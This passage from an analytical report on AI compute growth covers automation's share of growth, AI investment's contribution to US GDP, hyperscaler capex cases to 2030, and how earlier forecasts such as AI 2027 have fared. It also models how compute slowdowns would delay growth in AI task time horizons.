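The comparison depends on how much automation the analyst removes. Without any automation, leading fabs could hardly operate, and almost all of today's AI compute would be lost. But the overhead hoists that carry wafers were already in use before sales of compute grew 2.5-fold in a recent year, so they can't explain that growth. To explain it, the analyst should remove only the automation companies added during that year.

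The cost-share bound suggests that automating half the labour in a fab would save about 1% of the cost of a wafer. For time, the largest specific claim is Instrumental's 14 days, which would raise the amount of compute in use by about 3.6% if it applied to every rack. Suppose companies achieved both in one year and the fab saving reduced the total cost of compute by the full 1%. They would have about 4.6% more compute. Automation's share of growth on a logarithmic scale would then be:

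ln(1.046) ÷ ln(2.5) = 5%

Companies almost certainly did not achieve both improvements everywhere in a single year, so 5% is probably too high. Automation could have saved more time elsewhere, for example by helping a fab reach full output sooner, but no company has published figures on this. The cost saving is already part of the growth in performance per dollar, so adding it to that growth would count it twice.

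The estimate applies only to recent growth. If machines became able to do most construction and factory work, automation's share could be much larger, even if investors still paid for everything.

### Drawing boundaries with incomplete data

Carpinelli and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how much AI investment added to US economic growth in 2025. They could not isolate AI in the national accounts, so they measured investment in all information technology and software and labeled the figure accordingly. It covers more than AI, but readers know what it includes.

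They then subtracted imports. A server made in Mexico counts as investment when a US company buys it, but Mexican workers and companies produced it. This correction reduced technology investment's contribution to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3 points. With imports subtracted, technology investment accounted for about 20% of growth over the first nine months of the year. The research firm Evercore ISI, which did not subtract imports, put AI's contribution at 70% for the first half of the year.

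They also separated final sales from sales to other producers. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription adds directly to GDP, but a car maker's subscription is a cost of making cars, so the price of the cars already includes it. The funding ledger cancels payments between labs and cloud companies for the same reason.

Carpinelli and colleagues also checked their result by measuring what each industry produced, and found that technology industries accounted for about 40% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The two results differ partly because the second method includes AI services and other technology output as well as new investment. Publishing both results is more informative than choosing one, and a funding ledger should similarly show both cash and yearly cost.

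Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate that a data centre can pay for itself in about a year is less reliable. Cloud companies' list prices in October 2025 came to at least $6.6 million a year for a rack that cost $4.5 million to install. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that a one-gigawatt campus would hold about 5,850 similar racks, which would earn about $39 billion a year at those prices. OpenAI paid about a third of that per gigawatt in 2025. At OpenAI's price, a $41 billion campus would take about 3.6 years to pay for itself after running costs. Part of the price difference comes from OpenAI's older chips, and much of the rest probably comes from discounts for large customers. Carpinelli and colleagues say they could not measure discounts or idle time.

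### What companies do not publish

Hyperscalers mostly describe their AI spending without giving exact figures. For 2025, Alphabet said that "a majority" of its planned $75 billion would go towards servers and data centres, which could mean anything from $38 billion to almost the full amount. Amazon used "vast majority" for a budget of more than $100 billion, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. If AI's true share of the five companies' 2026 capex were 90% instead of 75%, AI revenue would pay for 5–14% of AI capex instead of 6–17%, and speculative capital would still provide most of the money.

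Private contracts could change the balance between internal and external money much more. In October 2026, Mark Habib, who leads digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, said hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh likewise finds that leases, joint ventures and separate project companies obscure what the hyperscalers may have to pay.

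These projects often do not appear in hyperscalers' capex either. One example is the $34.5 billion that lenders committed to Anthropic's TPU racks. If the borrower spent all of it in 2026, including the racks would raise total AI capex to about $614 billion, and the deal would provide almost 6% of the money. Including every such deal would raise the share of external finance, but nobody has a complete list.

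Data on fab productivity are the hardest to get. To measure what automation achieved, an analyst would need to know how many good chips a fab made, how many hours its employees worked and how long it took to reach full output, before and after it automated. Chipmakers treat most of this as a trade secret. Until one publishes such figures, any estimate of automation's share will depend mainly on suppliers' claims and on assumptions about labour costs.

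## How fast is AI compute likely to grow from here?

The stock of AI compute will probably grow to slightly more than double its size in 2027. By around 2030, it is likely to be growing by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year. Estimates based on companies' cash and estimates based on factory capacity both give roughly this range. Faster growth would require AI revenue to almost triple every year and chipmakers to expand much faster than they now plan.

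### How budgets connect compute and capability

More compute lets labs train more capable models, which earn more revenue and lead investors to expect more. Revenue and investment then pay for more compute. A disappointing model can have the opposite effect, lowering expectations and shrinking the next budget.

Tom Davidson published an early mathematical model of this loop in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three main equations, one for producing goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labour and compute, and accounts for the share of tasks that AI has automated. The equations also set how easily one input can replace another, so a shortage of workers can hold back research even when compute is plentiful. The results determine the model's capital, compute and level of automation in the next period.

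Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or compute. They concentrate on the software loop, in which AI helps improve its own algorithms. One round of it works like this:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient, which has the same effect as 1% more training compute.
2. This raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.065 points.
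3. The better model makes AI research more productive, by a certain percentage per point.
4. Each extra 1% of research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.

The loop sustains itself if each 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. For that to happen, one index point has to make research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain has been only about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on. The loop speeds up progress but dies out unless labs keep adding people or compute.

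The conclusion depends on two uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is too high. A survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. But the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also cite a tenfold estimate, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. They expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop could soon become self-sustaining.

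Cunningham and colleagues also describe the loop through budgets but leave measuring it for later work. By their figures, ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points. Together, these rules of thumb imply that ten times as much training compute brings in roughly ten times as much revenue.

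If so, a lab that spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute could keep growing at a steady rate, and better algorithms or cheaper chips could make it grow faster. But both rules rest on trends that may have had other causes, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to build data centres, train models and find customers. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that labs' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They say researchers still need to measure how much those expectations change when models improve.

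### Two cases for yearly purchases

If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, and shortages do not raise prices, the annual growth factor for compute purchases is 1.35 times the growth factor for spending.

In the slow case, spending grows 23% a year, the recent growth rate of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. This could happen if lenders and shareholders stopped letting capex grow faster than operating cash flow. In the fast case, spending keeps growing 70% a year, as capex has recently.

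Both cases start from the $772 billion that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026. If chip sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, companies will buy about 34 million H100-equivalents, and the stock will be about 54 million at the end of the year.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 23% a year | 70% a year |
| Growth in yearly purchases | about 1.7× | 2.3× |
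| Growth of the stock in 2027 | 2.0× | 2.4× |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 110 million | 132 million |
| Stock at the end of 2030 | about 620 million | about 1.7 billion |
| Hyperscaler capex in 2030 | $1.8 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Total capex, 2026–2030 | $6.1 trillion | $14.6 trillion |

The table doesn't subtract retired chips. If every chip lasted exactly four years, retirements would remove 54 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, or 9% of the stock in the slow case and 3% in the fast case.

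Analysts' long-range forecasts are close to the slow case. S&P Global expects the five companies to spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, compared with $6.1 trillion in the slow case. For 2027, though, analysts' forecasts imply that spending will grow about 40–50%, so compute purchases would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2. Analysts' forecasts have repeatedly been too low, so growth could exceed the slow case. Even if spending stopped growing, compute purchases would still rise 35% a year because chips keep improving.

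The fast case requires far more revenue than the slow one. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably earn about $90 billion combined in 2026. To match hyperscaler capex by 2030, their revenue would have to grow 2.1-fold a year in the slow case and 2.9-fold in the fast one. OpenAI's revenue has recently been growing about threefold a year, but sustaining that for four more years is much harder than achieving it for one. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project values the automation of the whole economy at around $40 trillion a year. The fast case's 2030 revenue of $6.4 trillion would be about a sixth of that, which fits with AI doing a large part of all paid work by then.

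### What physical limits and automation would change

Factories could probably make enough chips for the slow case, but not for the fast case at constant prices. Advanced packaging capacity was on course to grow about 40% in 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate and chips of the same size do 35% more computation each year, compute purchases can grow 1.9-fold a year. If spending grew 70% a year while chip supply grew only 40%, chip prices would rise about 21% a year.

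Chip factories could become the tighter limit later, since ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by only about 30% a year. If chip production grew at the same rate, compute purchases would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

AI 2027 forecast a somewhat sharper slowdown. It projected that production of AI chips would grow 1.65-fold a year until 2027, limited by packaging and memory, and about 1.25-fold a year after that, once wafers became scarce. If chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, the later rate implies that AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. The slow case gives the same growth rate based on cash flow alone, so companies might run short of money and wafers at about the same time.

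Local opposition could also delay construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that opponents stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years, which is only 11% of what the hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026 alone. Many developers can also move to another site. Opposition would matter more if it spread to most of the places with spare electricity.

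Automation will probably make little difference before 2029. AI 2027 predicted that AI would help labs design specialised chips, raising the average efficiency of chips in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. This would add about 9% to that year's compute. Even if companies achieved the largest gains recently claimed for automation in factories and construction, this would add only about another 5%, as a one-time increase. In the 2030s, full automation could let compute grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 each year, enough to offset much of the slowdown caused by scarce fabs.

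### How AI 2027's forecast has done so far

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It estimated how fast chips would improve and how fast factories could expand, then multiplied the two. We can now check some of its figures.

| | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced in 2025 | 11 million | 13–14 million |
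| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Power needed by AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $579 billion by the five hyperscalers |
| Leading lab's revenue run rate, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion at Anthropic, about $50 billion at OpenAI |

AI 2027's forecast for the stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low, but its growth rate was much further off. It projected that the stock would roughly double in 2025, when it actually tripled. Its starting estimate was too high, at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 compared with 6.9 million in Epoch AI's data, and this partly offset the error in growth.

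AI 2027's forecast for 2026 may also be too low. It put production at 25 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter less than the 34 million that continued 2.5-fold growth would bring. Both cases above also pass 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

AI 2027's largest error was in power. It implies about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, while the later estimates imply about 1.5. Part of the gap may come from counting different equipment, but a government that used AI 2027 to plan its electricity supply would have expected only about half the demand.

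AI 2027's forecasts for the leading lab have been good so far. It predicted that the lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, partly because its share of the world total would rise, and OpenAI's compute grew 4.4-fold in 2025. It also forecast that the leading lab would have about 10 gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number that year. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year before that.

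### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Europe 2031 expects growth to slow from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. Although its 2.2 looks like AI 2027's 2.25, the two forecasts use different units. Europe 2031 measures gigawatts, and each gigawatt supports more computation every year. If computation per watt improves 1.35-fold a year, its forecast becomes:

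| | Growth in gigawatts | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| Average from 2026 to 2031 | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| 2031 | 1.25× | 1.7× |

Europe 2031 therefore expects compute to be growing about as fast in 2031 as in the slow case. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the scenario draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work, including a then-unpublished forecast. Europe 2031's path to about 370 gigawatts in 2031 implies about 300 in 2030, almost a third less than the 435 gigawatts the AI Futures Project expected in 2025 for that year.

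The energy research company Enverus is more pessimistic. It expects factories to produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Even if they made that many every year from 2026 to 2031, the total would be 150 gigawatts, while Europe 2031 needs about 340 gigawatts of new capacity in those years. If Enverus counts only the chips' own power, the total would be about 300 gigawatts, because a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

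Much of the disagreement is about how much of the world's EUV capacity AI will use. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Europe 2031 assumed 50%. At 30%, the machines could make enough chips for at most about 260 gigawatts, well short of its forecast. AI companies may be able to outbid phone and computer makers for more capacity than Enverus expects, but they would have to do so on a very large scale for Europe 2031's forecast to be right.

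AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which governments limit growth. The group recommends this future but gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo explains in the interview that countries hold growth to one doubling a year with a cap-and-trade system for compute. In such a system, governments usually issue a fixed number of permits, which companies can buy and sell.

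In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with negotiated limits on robot production, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement. That works out to about 70% a year, which is within the range of Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy.

If the limit applied to compute itself, it would have little effect at first, because compute may be growing less than twofold a year by then. It would slow growth only if robots removed the constraints on building fabs. *AI 2040* is therefore more useful as an estimate of what automation could do than as evidence of how fast the present supply chain can grow.

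### Do longer lead times slow investment?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer to produce results. A thousandfold expansion at once would cost trillions of dollars and could fail, so investors should prefer to expand about tenfold, see what the new compute earns and then decide again. The wait between decisions grows each time because larger expansions take longer to build.

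| What a lab needs | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

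From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. Investors have to wait at every stage, so the total delay is much longer than one extra lead time.

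Epoch AI is less sure about the size of this effect than its direction. Elsewhere in the article, it uses eight months per tenfold increase as its main estimate but considers four months plausible. It also notes that investors might learn to predict returns from tests of AI models without waiting for sales, and that automation could speed up construction.

Spending did not slow down in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, about three times as much as in 2025. Growth of 2.2-fold would have brought it to $35 billion. Hyperscaler capex was on course to grow about 75%. Anthropic had committed to spending $895 billion over many years, so it was ordering new data centres before seeing what earlier ones earned.

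Investors could commit money without waiting two years for a particular data centre to open because they had other evidence of future demand. Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold in a year on the compute it already had, and customers still wanted more than it could supply. If revenue growth slowed, investors might want proof that existing sites were profitable before they funded more.

The construction part of the argument has held up better. Data centre delays led Microsoft to cut its 2026 budget, and ASML could not meet all demand for its machines. But some lead times were shorter than Epoch AI expected. TSMC's latest Tainan fab, which copies an existing process, should take less than two years from announcement to production, whereas Epoch AI estimated four to five years for a new leading-edge fab.

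Long lead times also make growth in compute harder to stop, because companies remain bound by contracts they signed years earlier. Growth could therefore stay fast for a year or two after investors lose confidence, then slow sharply.

### What slower compute would mean for AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

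In their model, compute helps in two ways. Labs use some of it to train larger models and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. With growth rates measured on a log scale, and using figures from the paper, the model is:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth of experimental compute

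Suppose a lab gradually increases both kinds of compute tenfold. The additional training compute lengthens its models' time horizon 2.8-fold, and better algorithms lengthen it another 2.7-fold, for a total of about 7.7-fold. If compute grows half as fast on a log scale, so does the time horizon.

Compute purchases grow 2.3-fold a year in the faster case and 1.66-fold in the slower one. If labs' research compute grew at the faster rate and this doubled the time horizon every seven months, slowing to the slower rate would lengthen the doubling time to about 11.5 months.

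Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same but training compute differs. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced its size with its training data. The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests rather than measured directly.

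They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slower growth, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. It would reach an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed.

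The delay could be even longer. In the tests, the gains from extra compute shrank slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues included this effect, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. Halving compute growth then cut the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only thing limiting research on algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say their forecast would fail if one began.

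The main reply is that better AI can get more out of the same compute by choosing more useful experiments or writing more efficient code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper on the original trend, METR expects a shortage of compute to slow progress somewhat, though more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. METR also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. There are signs that this is starting. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

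Even well-chosen experiments still have to be run. Some new algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs, so a lab with fixed compute might discover improvements it cannot fully use. The disagreement therefore depends on how far AI systems doing research can substitute for compute. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this for human researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

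Recent progress does not settle the question either. Kokotajlo thinks time horizons have started to grow faster than the old trend, although METR's tests have become too easy to measure the best models well. Such an acceleration could mean that AI is already speeding up research, but it could also be due to OpenAI's compute, which grew unusually fast in 2025.

Labs could also delay a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the world's stock grew 1.7-fold a year while their combined share rose from 25% to 75% over four years, their compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. They would have to outbid other users for chips, and Google and Meta would be reluctant to give up their own. Once the labs had most of the world's compute, their supply could grow only as fast as chipmakers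 increased the total.
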